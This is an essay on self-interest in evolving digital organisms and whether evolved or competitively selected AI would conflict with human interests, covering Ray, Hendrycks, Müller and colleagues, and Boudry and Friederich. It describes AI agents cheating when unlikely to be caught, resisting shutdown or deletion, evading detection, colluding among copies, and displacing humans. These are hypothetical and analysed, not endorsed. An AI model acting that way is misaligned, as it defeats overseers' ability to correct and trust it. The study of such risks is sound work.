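# Self-interest in evolving digital organisms, and whether confined artificial life can have goals that conflict with human interests

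## Digital organisms, natural selection and the meanings of self-interest

The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the first computer systems in which programs evolve. In *Living Together*, a section of his essay *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (1994), he warned that "even the interests of confined digital organisms may conflict with our own". Judging this warning requires a little population genetics and care about what "interests" means.

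### Programs that copy themselves

A digital organism is a program that copies itself with occasional errors, passes those errors on to its copies, and competes with other such programs for computing resources. The ambition to create life this way is about as old as the digital computer. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces it to the theoretical work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the early experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli.

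The resources are processor time, which an organism needs to run its instructions, and free memory, which it needs to store a new copy of itself. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of living space.

*Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) describes Avida as the most widely used software for this kind of research. An Avida organism consists of a list of instructions, its genome, and a simulated processor that carries them out. Some of the instructions copy the genome, one instruction at a time, into a new region of memory. Now and then a copying error, called a mutation, puts a randomly chosen instruction in place of the original. Some mutations make no difference, and most of the rest slow the copying down or stop it, but *Genetically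 integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* notes that occasionally one speeds it up.

Ordinary computer viruses also copy themselves, but Ray left them out of the class because he thought them unlikely to evolve. Standard machine language is "brittle" because almost none of the possible programs in it work, so a random change to a working program almost always breaks it. His remedy was a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program inside a real one, with a machine language he designed to tolerate random changes.

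The virtual machine also confines the organisms, because their instructions run only on its simulated processor. Outside it, the code is inert data, which Ray considered no more dangerous than a word processor's text file. This confinement was partly deliberate. Ray said the most urgent reason not to breed organisms in the language of real machines was the risk of creating viruses that could evolve and would be hard to eradicate.

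### Lewontin's three conditions

Is what happens in Avida natural selection, or an imitation of it? The usual way to decide is to check it against a list that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew up in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Individuals that differ survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
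3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while these three conditions hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, but he thinks it needs reformulating and offers two new versions. Lewontin made a stronger claim in 1985, that the three conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, in a passage quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*.

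The list leaves a lot out. It contains no DNA and no particular mechanism of inheritance, and it doesn't require the individuals to be alive. It doesn't even require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection, Lewontin pointed out, if one divides faster than the other. (Digital organisms do face scarcity, because the memory fills up, but that is a fact about computers and no part of the logic.)

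His most relevant illustration is a test-tube experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, with raw materials and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules. When the mixture also contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, so the mutant took over. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and neither had an advantage. The RNA evolved resistance to the chemical, although nobody would say that loose molecules in a solution were trying to resist it.

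Avida's programs undergo real natural selection, just as the RNA does, because they vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and some variants copy themselves faster than others.

Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reviews half a century of attempts at digital evolution and finds that such systems tend to show a burst of novelty and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. He concludes that self-copying, heritable mutation and selection are not enough by themselves to explain the open-ended growth of complexity in nature. This matters for Ray's warning because showing that a population of programs is under selection doesn't show that selection will make the programs capable of much.

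### Who decides what counts as fit

A variant's fitness is the number of copies it can be expected to leave, relative to its rivals. The number is an expectation because luck affects the outcome in any particular case. Fitness is relative because a program that copies itself in 500 steps does well among programs that need 800 but badly among programs that need 150. Taylor points out in *Creativity in Evolution* that an organism's fitness therefore changes whenever its neighbours change, even if its own code stays the same.

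In much of digital evolution, though, people write a fitness function, a score that stands for their goal and determines which programs the computer will copy. Engineers mostly work this way. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare this method to horse breeding. Someone who wants a walking robot might score each control program by how far the robot gets before it falls, then breed from the programs that got farthest.

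The alternative has no score or target. Programs compete for processor time and memory, and selection happens only because some copy themselves before they disappear. Ray thought this difference was fundamental. He argued that under a fitness function, the "organism" is typically a passive data structure that the simulator copies if it passes the test. Programs that copy themselves can evolve ways of life that no experimenter had in mind, and are free, in his phrase, to "invent their own fitness functions".

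The division is less clean than Ray's wording suggests. In Avida, organisms copy themselves and compete for space, as in nature, but the experimenter can also reward certain logical operations with extra processor time. An organism that computes NAND on two numbers from its environment then runs faster, and so copies itself faster. Ortega and colleagues describe this as a selective pressure added to the existing pressure toward a genome that takes fewer instructions to copy. Systems in which people set the goal can also be intermediate cases. Taylor cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who evolved sorting programs against a population of test lists that scored by defeating the programs. Each population kept changing the challenge the other faced, but people had set the rules. Even where organisms do all their own copying, some researchers hold that the programmer has always designed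 part of the reproductive process in advance. Taylor thinks the extent of this depends on how the system separates organism from environment.

It seems better, then, to ask of any given system how much of the selection people specify, and whether they could change it.

### How a 5% advantage takes over

Suppose that one organism in every 1,000 carries a mutation that lets it leave 5% more copies per generation than the others. The simplest way to follow what happens is through the odds, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. They start at 1 to 999. Each generation multiplies them by 1.05, so that after t generations

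odds = (1/999) × 1.05^t

Carriers make up half the population when the odds reach 1. That happens when 1.05^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.05, or about 142 generations.

The carriers spread slowly at first, making up about 1.1% of the population after 50 generations and about 12% after 100, but they are close to 95% by generation 200. Ray (1994) reports more than 1,500 generations in a single overnight run in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, so 142 generations would take roughly a tenth of the night.

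The same formula applies to living things. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* uses it for two strains of a bacterium that compete inside cultured fruit fly cells. Lewontin gives an example with a much larger advantage from *Oenothera*, the evening primrose genus, in which pollen with one version of a gene outdoes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1. At that rate, the losing version becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations if nothing opposes the process.

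The calculation keeps the advantage fixed at 5%. According to *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, this is right when the two types don't interact and crowding affects both equally. But digital organisms often interact. Some of Ray's evolved into parasites, which did well while they were rare and badly once they had used up their hosts.

The calculation also leaves out chance. When an Avida population is full, each newborn replaces a randomly chosen organism, as *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* describes, so a beneficial mutant can be lost before it has copied itself once. By a rule of thumb from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, restated in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, the chance that a single mutant eventually takes over is about twice its advantage divided by the variance in the number of offspring. With a 5% advantage and a variance of 1, that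 chance is 10%, so about nine in ten such mutants die out, most of them early. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the loss in the first generation alone at up to about 37% for a mutation of small benefit. A starting frequency of one in 1,000 is therefore a single organism that will probably disappear in a population of 1,000, but 1,000 carriers whose eventual takeover is close to certain in a population of a million.

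None of this requires the program to want anything. The 5% advantage might come from losing a redundant instruction, which makes the program shorter, so it finishes copying itself sooner. Its share of the population then grows because the advantage compounds over generations.

### Three things "self-interest" can mean

In *Living Together*, Ray moves quickly between survival, well-being and interests, although these are different things. He writes that each evolving species does whatever it can to secure its own survival, "with no regard for the well-being of other genetic groups", and a paragraph or two later he speaks of the organisms' "interests".

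A lineage's evolutionary interest is whatever would increase the number of its copies, whether or not anything in the organism represents that outcome. The 5% mutant and Spiegelman's RNA both have evolutionary interests in this sense. Ray clearly means this kind of interest in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), where he calls evolution basically selfish, measures success by the genes an individual leaves behind, and says the process works "mindlessly".

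Even this modest notion depends on whose copies one counts. Lewontin's main point in 1970 was that selection can act on genes, cells, organisms and whole populations at once, and in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle reproduces faster than its normal counterpart inside the cell, but a cell left with only the mutant kind dies. Certain gene variants in house mice get into more than the expected share of sperm, although they kill or sterilise mice that inherit them from both parents. The variants that cause sterility can wipe out a small population. So it can't be quite right that each species does whatever it can to survive, because selection favours whatever copies faster now, even when that harms the species.

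A goal, unlike an evolutionary interest, is a state of affairs that a system represents and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. A chess program has a goal in this thin sense, since it compares positions, picks moves that lead toward checkmate, and finds another line if its opponent closes one off. Such flexibility is decent evidence of a goal, and a loop that copies instructions until it reaches the end of the genome doesn't obviously have any. Goals and evolutionary interests also differ in content. People like sugar because a taste for it once helped their ancestors leave descendants, but their goal is to eat something sweet. An evolved program could likewise come to represent and pursue something without ever representing its own survival. The chess program has a goal but no evolutionary interest, because nobody is copying it with errors.

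Finally, welfare is what is good for the organism itself. It is disputed whether a program can have welfare, and many philosophers would say that it depends on whether the program can feel anything. Reproductive success doesn't guarantee welfare. Farming has made chickens one of the most numerous birds on Earth, but few people would call life in a battery cage good for the hen.

Ray's plans for useful software show how these meanings differ. He expected people to breed digital organisms for data processing and then "neuter" them, so that they could work but no longer copy themselves. Neutering goes against the lineage's evolutionary interest by definition, but it frustrates a goal only if the program represents copying itself as something to bring about, and it harms the program only if the program has a welfare. Anyone who says that the neutered program "wouldn't like it" is claiming both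 that it has such a goal and that it has a welfare, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### What a conflict would be about

The most basic kind of conflict with human interests is over resources, when digital organisms use something that people want for themselves. This requires very little sophistication. A computer worm can clog a network without evolving. Ray thought the danger was greater for artificial life built in hardware or chemistry, because such organisms would share physical space with people and might consume the same materials. To avoid conflict over resources, he proposed that a network-wide reserve for digital organisms run on donated spare processor time, as a low-priority background task on each machine.

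Conflict over purpose arises when a program does something other than what people built or bred it for. It requires people to have had a purpose, so it occurs mainly in evolution under a fitness function. Lehman and colleagues compare the typical case to a genie that grants a wish literally. The programs score well on the researchers' measure, and the researchers discover that they ask for the wrong thing. The program needn't be hostile or have any goal, because the mismatch is between the measure people wrote and what they intended.

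People usually fear conflict over control, in which a system resists correction or deletion. Ray's example was the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers become conscious, take the attempt to switch them off as a threat, and defend themselves with nuclear weapons. Those computers have goals and a plan, but resistance can also come from selection alone. Ray also imagined that organisms loose on a network might evolve ways to escape people's attempts to stop them. Spiegelman's RNA had already evolved resistance to a poison in a similar way. If people delete whatever they can detect, the variants that are harder to detect leave more copies, and after enough rounds the population is hard to delete.

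The two routes to resistance would look alike from outside but have very different requirements. Resistance by selection requires a population, heritable differences in how easily people can remove its members, and repeated attempts that leave some survivors, so a complete deletion on the first try prevents it from evolving. A system that represents its own continuation as a goal and understands what deletion is could in principle resist the first attempt.

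Confinement rules out conflict over computing resources. The owner of a virtual machine decides in advance how much memory and processor time it gets, so a greedier organism inside takes resources from its neighbours, not from the owner. The confined organisms in Ray's warning could therefore conflict with human interests only over purpose or control. Even then, they could affect people only through peripherals, the devices or connections that let a program act outside its machine, and Ray wanted to restrict these.

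## The case that evolved software will put its own survival first

Ray's warning is part of an argument that writers have developed for more than three decades. They agree that when software is copied with variation, the variants best at getting copied will come to dominate the population, and that people can't assume this will benefit them. They disagree about what selects the variants and how intelligent the software must be to become dangerous.

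### Farmer and Belin on economic pressure

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), which they wrote for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann had asked what people should be thinking about but weren't. Farmer and Belin answered that a new class of organisms would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first of them, and the organisms would then reproduce and evolve into something else.

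They thought this would happen whether or not anyone studied artificial life as a science, because there was too much money in it. One of their examples was a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and copy themselves. The study concluded that 100 metric tons of material on the lunar surface would be enough to start the process. The machines would then multiply on their own, so the return on the first shipment would be almost unlimited.

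Farmer and Belin expected the first artificial organisms to be simple tools. They thought economic and political pressure would make the organisms more sophisticated until they matched or surpassed people at processing information and might compete with them. They estimated that the brain has about ten billion neurons, each handling about 100 bits a second, and noted that computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, computers would equal the brain in raw hardware around 2025, and even an error of a factor of 1,000 would move the date by only twenty years. They were much less sure about software, but thought that if it needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs, artificial life should fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century.

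Farmer and Belin also argued that these organisms would evolve far faster than living ones. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that giraffes passed on necks lengthened by stretching, but giraffes have to wait for a helpful mutation. Culture does evolve the way Lamarck described, because people teach one another what they have learned. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve this way too, because their genomes would be computer files that a designer could read and edit. People would do the editing at first, much as engineers revise a car's blueprints from one model to the next. Sufficiently intelligent organisms could later edit their own genomes.

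None of this makes the organisms selfish. Farmer and Belin thought the organisms' character would depend on what people built them for, and they feared their use in war. Their example came from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which the two sides in a conflict surround their planet with self-reproducing weapons satellites. Each side learns to jam the other's satellites, so both give their own more autonomy, until the ring becomes an ecology of hostile machines that nobody on the ground controls. If people built such machines and later changed their minds, they might already be unable to dismantle them.

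Organisms built for productive work might instead make people rich, and the most intelligent of them might behave better than people do. Farmer and Belin thought humanity could be the first species to create its own successor, and they called the refusal to consider this "a shallow anthropocentrism".

### Ray on selection inside the box

In a 1994 essay in the first volume of the journal *Artificial Life*, Ray argued that the danger comes from selection itself, even if nobody builds a weapon. Whatever people intend when they start an evolving population, its lineages come to do what keeps them going. Ray therefore wanted to confine every freely evolving artificial system at least until people understood what it could do. He allowed, in a parenthesis, that intelligent species might be the one exception to evolution's disregard for others. Most later writers think intelligence would make the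 problem worse.

Confinement limits what the organisms can reach, but selection still favours whatever copies itself best. Ray therefore wanted to restrict peripherals. In *Living Together*, he counted even the nuclear weapons of *Terminator 2* among the computers' "peripheral devices".

Peripherals also matter for a reason Ray didn't spell out. Suppose an evolving population controls a screen, and its owner wipes the dull populations and gives copies of the lively ones to friends. The owner's attention then affects which lineages get copied, so selection will favour patterns that hold it, whether or not the owner benefits from watching. Without the screen, no variant could gain by affecting the owner.

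Ray was hopeful all the same. Millions of species evolve freely on the same planet as people without threatening to destroy them, and he pointed out that people do most of the threatening. He expected digital organisms to settle into two kinds of relationship that already exist with plants and animals:

- **Sterilised workers.** These are the neutered data-processing programs, which people would breed as they breed cattle and rice. They would work in environments free of "genetic operators", the processes such as mutation that alter a genome.
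- **Digital aquariums.** People would keep whole ecosystems of digital organisms for company and for their beauty. These would go on evolving, with or without some breeding, but would have no dangerous peripherals.

Ray's workers would be safe because they could no longer evolve, even if their jobs gave them some effect on the world. The organisms in his aquarium would go on evolving, but they would be safe because they could affect so little. Together, his proposals come close to a rule that no software should be free both to evolve and to affect the world. Most of the later alarm is about software that would be free to do both.

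Ray had no sympathy for those in his field who hoped that artificial life would replace organic life and spread through the universe. They called this the natural next step in evolution and argued that similar takeovers had happened twice before, when DNA and its relatives replaced clays as the genetic material and when culture replaced genes in human beings. Ray answered that, whatever came before DNA, the change was more the origin of life than the replacement of one form of life by another, and that culture had added a layer on top of genetic evolution without replacing it. He thought organic life could expand into space with the help of intelligent machines that don't replicate.

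In *Living Together*, a short passage among the essay's closing challenges, Ray foresaw a possible "struggle for dominance between organic and synthetic organisms". He thought people would find it hard even to agree on the best outcome, and doubted that they would get to choose it. He expected the outcome to emerge from the bottom up, through the interactions of those involved.

Two years later, in *Digital Evolution*, Ray (1996) described a deliberate effort to reduce human control so that artificial evolution would run as it had in nature. Ray had warned about freely evolving software, yet he was among those working to make it evolve more freely. This was consistent with his warning because the software ran inside a virtual machine with few peripherals.

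### Hendrycks on competition between companies

Ray's argument concerned programs that copy themselves in specially built environments. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied the same reasoning to AI systems that companies build and use. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doesn't need the systems to copy themselves. Companies can do it for them, by adopting the designs that perform well, imitating their rivals' better ones and letting the rest disappear. His argument runs roughly as follows:

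1. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, will vary, because users will give them different jobs, goals and restrictions.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and modify what already works.
3. Some designs will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will make people hand over decisions and drop safeguards, so human intentions will have less and less influence on which designs spread.
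5. Under those conditions, the designs that spread best will be selfish, in the sense that they gain influence at people's expense.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions again, and few people would object to them. Most of the dispute is about the other two.

For step 4, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has produced successful advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company realises that it can save effort by simply asking for a new campaign. The AI needs more freedom to carry out such open-ended requests, so the company gives it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and eventually the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to give their AI this freedom lose business to those that do. None of them wants to give up control in general, but each concession benefits the company that makes it. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and far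 from certain, and he claims only that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development. He also grants that unprecedented coordination between companies and governments could prevent the competition it depends on.

The argument for step 5 is mostly that less restricted agents have more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "never break the law" can do, and it can also cheat when cheating helps, so it will tend to perform better.

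Suppose that a chance to cheat comes up in one job out of 50 and doubles the earnings from that job. An agent that always takes the chance earns 2% more than an honest one. If copies follow earnings, the formula from the previous section shows cheats growing from one in 1,000 to half the population in about 349 generations. But suppose that people catch one attempt in ten, and that an agent that is caught gains nothing from the attempt and loses the earnings of ten jobs. The average attempt then loses a tenth of a job's earnings, and the honest agents spread instead. Selection for selfishness therefore depends on how often people catch it and how they respond. An agent that can tell a safe opportunity from a risky one will cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught, so detection has to improve as the agents do.

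Hendrycks adds that all this could happen quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. He imagines AI systems that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand modifications an hour, about 700 million generations would pass in an 80-year human lifetime. But training a large AI model takes weeks or months, so this rate is only possible for changes that don't require retraining, such as edits to an agent's instructions or to the ordinary code around the model.

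### Why altruism might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Hendrycks mentions ants, whose workers spend their lives helping their relatives, so he has to explain why AI systems wouldn't evolve to help people. He reviews the mechanisms that foster altruism among humans and argues that they might fail with AI.

Kin selection is altruism towards relatives. By a rule due to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads when

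r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene. Full siblings have an r of one half, so it pays to help a sibling who gains more than twice what the help costs. An AI system and a person share no lineage, so r is zero and no benefit to the person is large enough. Two copies of the same program have an r of 1. Kin selection therefore gives no support to kindness towards people, and it gives strong support to cooperation between copies, possibly against people.

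Reciprocity doesn't require relatedness. Helping pays when the favour comes back, and in the simplest models the condition is

w × b > c

where b is now the value of the returned favour and w is the chance that it comes. People currently provide the electricity, the chips and the repairs, so b is enormous and an AI system would do well to stay on good terms with them. Hendrycks's worry is about what happens when AI systems no longer depend on people in this way. If b falls far enough, the inequality fails even when w is close to 1, because the person reliably returns a favour that is worth very little. Indirect reciprocity, in which a helper gains a good reputation and third parties reward it, has the same weakness if the third parties worth impressing are other AI systems.

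Group selection can favour altruism when groups of cooperators outdo groups of cheats. But if including people slows a group down, the most successful group might be made up only of cooperating AI systems.

The last possible sources of altruism are morality and reason. Farmer and Belin hoped that great intelligence would bring enlightened behaviour, and an agent can come to care about others by thinking about ethics, but Hendrycks includes this among the sources that might fail. Selection doesn't favour a moral conclusion for being correct. If acting on the conclusion takes resources away from reproduction, agents that never reach it will spread faster.

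For the same reason, Hendrycks doesn't think building some safe AI systems would solve the problem. Other developers would build less altruistic systems, which would outcompete the safe ones. His claim is about which designs come to dominate a population, so a well-behaved agent is evidence against it only if its good behaviour also helps it spread.

### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on losing control of reproduction

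The most developed version of this argument is *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 by Viktor Müller (who studies the evolution of viruses), Luc Steels (an AI researcher) and Eörs Szathmáry (a theoretical biologist). They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think current trends may soon produce such systems.

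They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Their prediction about selfishness applies to the ecosystem scenario. They argue that once nobody controls the copying, even very simple replicators will reliably evolve ways to cheat, deceive and manipulate one another, and some will become parasites. They base this on biology and on decades of experiments with digital organisms, including Ray's.

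This makes their claim more careful than Hendrycks's, since he expects competition between companies to be enough even while people still choose which systems to use. They call for action because they think AI development is drifting from breeding towards an ecosystem, and they cite signs such as agents that deploy themselves and systems that improve their own learning rules. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but object that regulators can't apply it without a way to measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

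Selective breeding might also weaken people's control over AI. Farmers have bred cattle for milk for thousands of years without making them much better at escaping from fields, because milk has little to do with escaping. But people select AI for cognitive ability, and they can control cattle largely because humans have more of that ability. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of the paper, quotes its warning that such selection risks "closing the very gap that enables human control". He replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape.

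Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that the ability to evolve towards greater complexity may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, although much of the discussion of AI risk assumes that the danger begins when machines become more intelligent than people. They use the rabies virus to show that harm doesn't require intelligence. The virus has five genes and no brain, but it can make a dog aggressive while the dog's saliva is full of virus, so the dog bites and passes the infection on. Selection kept the variants that happened to have these effects, even though nothing in the virus represents dogs, biting or infection.

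Rabies is a good example, but the virus descends from viruses that had a very long time to adapt to animals. A new digital replicator would have no such history with people, so the comparison depends largely on how fast it could adapt to them.

Evolved software could also harm people without having any adaptation for harming them. A tall tree kills the seedlings under it by taking the light, although nothing about the tree evolved to kill seedlings. Software that reproduced across data centres would use processors and electricity that people want for other things. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, in describing the paper, lists both outcompeting people for resources and dominating them among the catastrophic risks. A virtual machine with a fixed allowance rules out this conflict over resources, which is one reason control over copying matters so much to the authors.

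Software would probably evolve faster than organisms do, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. Evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits, as Farmer and Belin also predicted, so each system would start with whatever its predecessors had learned. It could also improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 random mutations is useful, while one in ten changes is useful when proposed by a language model (a program trained on text, which can also write code). A lineage that relies on the model would wait a thousandth as long for each improvement.

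Bacteria sometimes become resistant to an antibiotic through horizontal gene transfer, picking up a gene that an unrelated lineage has already evolved. Open Forum explains that a language model could similarly predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that meets those needs and add it to itself.

However, the speed of evolution doesn't determine which traits spread. A breeder who uses a language model to propose variants also gets results sooner, but still gets the traits they select for. Faster evolution would give people less time to react if they lost control of selection.

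The paper places its argument within Szathmáry's theory of major evolutionary transitions, which are rare changes in what kind of thing evolves, such as the move from single cells to many-celled organisms. Evolvable AI could be another such transition, and Szathmáry has warned that it "will replace or at least dominate humans" if people fail to act. He thinks a successor to humans is possible and wants to prevent it, whereas Farmer and Belin were prepared to welcome one and Ray didn't believe in one.

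The authors therefore propose to restrict the replication of AI systems, to treat variants of a model as genetic material, and to change the selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. They want human control over reproduction to be centralised and complete, partly because they expect incomplete control to select for systems that evade it. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious or irreversible damage.

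### From leaving copies to wanting to survive

These arguments explain how software that promotes itself could spread, but they don't by themselves show that the software would have its own survival as a goal.

Ray hardly argues that evolved software will put its own survival first. His confined organisms have evolutionary interests that may clash with what people want, but the only machines in his discussion that set out to save themselves are the ones in the film. Farmer and Belin thought the goals would come from designers. They thought artificial life would need programs with "goal-seeking" behaviour that could extend themselves in response to their "needs" (the quotation marks are theirs), and they expected people to shape the "innate drives" of the first organisms. On this account, a machine might defend itself because an army had wanted it to.

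Hendrycks's argument relies on a broad definition of "selfish". He defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and says explicitly that it needs no intent. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring because their mother is soon ready to mate again, but the lion needn't have offspring in mind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, uses the word even more broadly. It counts an AI as selfish if the AI helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret, so a tool that did exactly what its users asked could be selfish in that sense.

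Yet Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about what they want. Boudry and Friederich, who dispute his conclusion in *The Selfish Machine?*, read him as predicting instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation. The definition of selfishness doesn't imply such drives, so predicting them requires a separate argument.

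Part of the case is Hendrycks's argument that many agents will preserve themselves because they can't achieve their goals if they stop functioning. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, assumes that the agents already have goals. It doesn't depend on evolution, so it would apply equally to a single agent that nobody ever copied. Boudry considers it weak and speculative.

There is also an evolutionary answer, which seems to be the strongest one available. Selection acts on what an agent does, so a reflex works as well as a goal when the same response always succeeds. But when threats keep changing, a fixed response soon fails, and an agent that represents its own continuation and looks for ways to secure it has an advantage. This tendency will spread if agents differ in it, their successors inherit it, and it gets them copied more. The scenario in which a language model looks for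 code that will help it replicate goes further, because the system represents its own replication and acts to bring it about, so its goal and its evolutionary interest would be the same.

The hardest condition to take for granted is that a tendency to put their own survival first gets agents copied more. Selection favors whatever gets an agent copied, and staying switched on is only one way to do that. An agent that shuts down whenever its owner asks, and sells a million copies because customers like that, leaves far more descendants than one that resists and sells none. The rabies virus is a more awkward example for optimists because it does harm without having goals, but customers don't choose which rabies viruses reproduce.

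## The case that software bred by people will serve people

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think that people select commercial AI systems much as they have bred dogs for thousands of years, whereas nobody chooses which rabies viruses reproduce. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they don't think Hendrycks can infer selfishness from that. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so both wild wolves and spaniels bred by people meet them.

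Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they think it greatly affects what the population evolves into.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Their framework comes from Godfrey-Smith, who argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He pictures an abstract "Darwinian space" in which each population is a point and each axis measures one feature of how it evolves. Clear-cut cases of natural selection sit close together, and marginal cases lie further out. The axes include:

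- how faithfully offspring copy their parents, since copying has to preserve improvements but still allow some change;
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether a small change in an organism usually makes only a small change in its fitness;
- how far success depends on an organism's own characteristics, and how far on accident;
- how specialised reproduction is, since most animals pass on genes only through eggs and sperm, while slime moulds have no such clear division of labour.

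In Ray's redesigned machine language, a random change no longer broke almost every program, which made the fitness landscape smoother. Most computer viruses are marginal examples of evolving software because their copies are identical, leaving no variation for selection to act on.

Boudry and Friederich add some differences between natural evolution and AI development. Wild animals mostly inherit from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow from rivals and older systems, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, and they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether the mutations in AI would be copying errors or deliberate changes. In animals and plants, copying errors generally affect at most one in ten billion DNA letters per generation, and computers usually copy a file with no errors.

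On these measures Ray's system, Tierra, is closer to wild animals than to commercial AI, although it too is software:

| | Wild animals | Dogs | Tierra | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and sex | Random mutation and sex | Random errors | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Typical step | Small | Small | Small | Small or very large |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From two parents | Usually from one parent | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
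| What decides which variants spread | Survival and mating | Breeders' preferences | Competition for memory and processor time | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
| Who controls reproduction | The animals | Mostly people | The programs | People |

Dogs differ from wild animals only in the last two rows of the table, and those differences were enough to turn wolves into spaniels. This is why Boudry and Friederich think guiding selection matters more than guiding variation. Plant breeders sometimes irradiate seeds to cause random mutations, and they can still get the crop they want because they choose which mutants to grow.

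Being a marginal case of Darwinian evolution wouldn't by itself make AI any safer. Boudry and Friederich list empires among the marginal cases, and empires have done harm. Any reassurance that AI will serve people has to come from what its breeders want.

### Docility in a ruthless market

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely meet this definition, since most choose their own mates. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek, and a dog that attacks people often dies before it can breed.

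Suppose that aggressive dogs would raise 5% more pups than gentle ones if people left them alone, but that people destroy one aggressive dog in ten before it breeds. Each aggressive dog then leaves 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many descendants as a gentle one, so the ratio of aggressive to gentle dogs halves about every 12 generations. Fierce competition among the dogs doesn't help the aggressive ones, because the competition is to satisfy the breeder. But if people catch and destroy fewer than about one in 21 aggressive dogs before they breed, the aggressive dogs spread anyway.

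Boudry and Friederich think that developers, customers and regulators select AI in much the same way. OpenAI built both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it decided what to develop and release. GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also try to weed out systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking, which puts those traits at a disadvantage.

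Hendrycks answers that competition will make companies drop their safeguards. Boudry and Friederich point to two industries where it didn't. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although critics once predicted that competition between providers would erode its safety standards.

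Aviation is a favorable example for this argument, though, because a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. An AI that cheats on its owner's behalf may harm someone else, in which case the owner has a reason to keep it and perhaps buy more like it.

Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two further differences. First, engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for anyone to make such a list. They reply that many uses will also bring many kinds of testing. Second, nobody fully understands how a large AI model works. They reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing about genes, although breeding occasionally led to disasters, such as poisonous potatoes.

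They conclude that selfish systems are unlikely to have an advantage as long as people's criteria are opposed to those of blind selection or unrelated to them. Unrelated criteria give less protection than they seem to. If customers choose AI only for its speed, their choices don't favor selfishness, but they don't remove it either.

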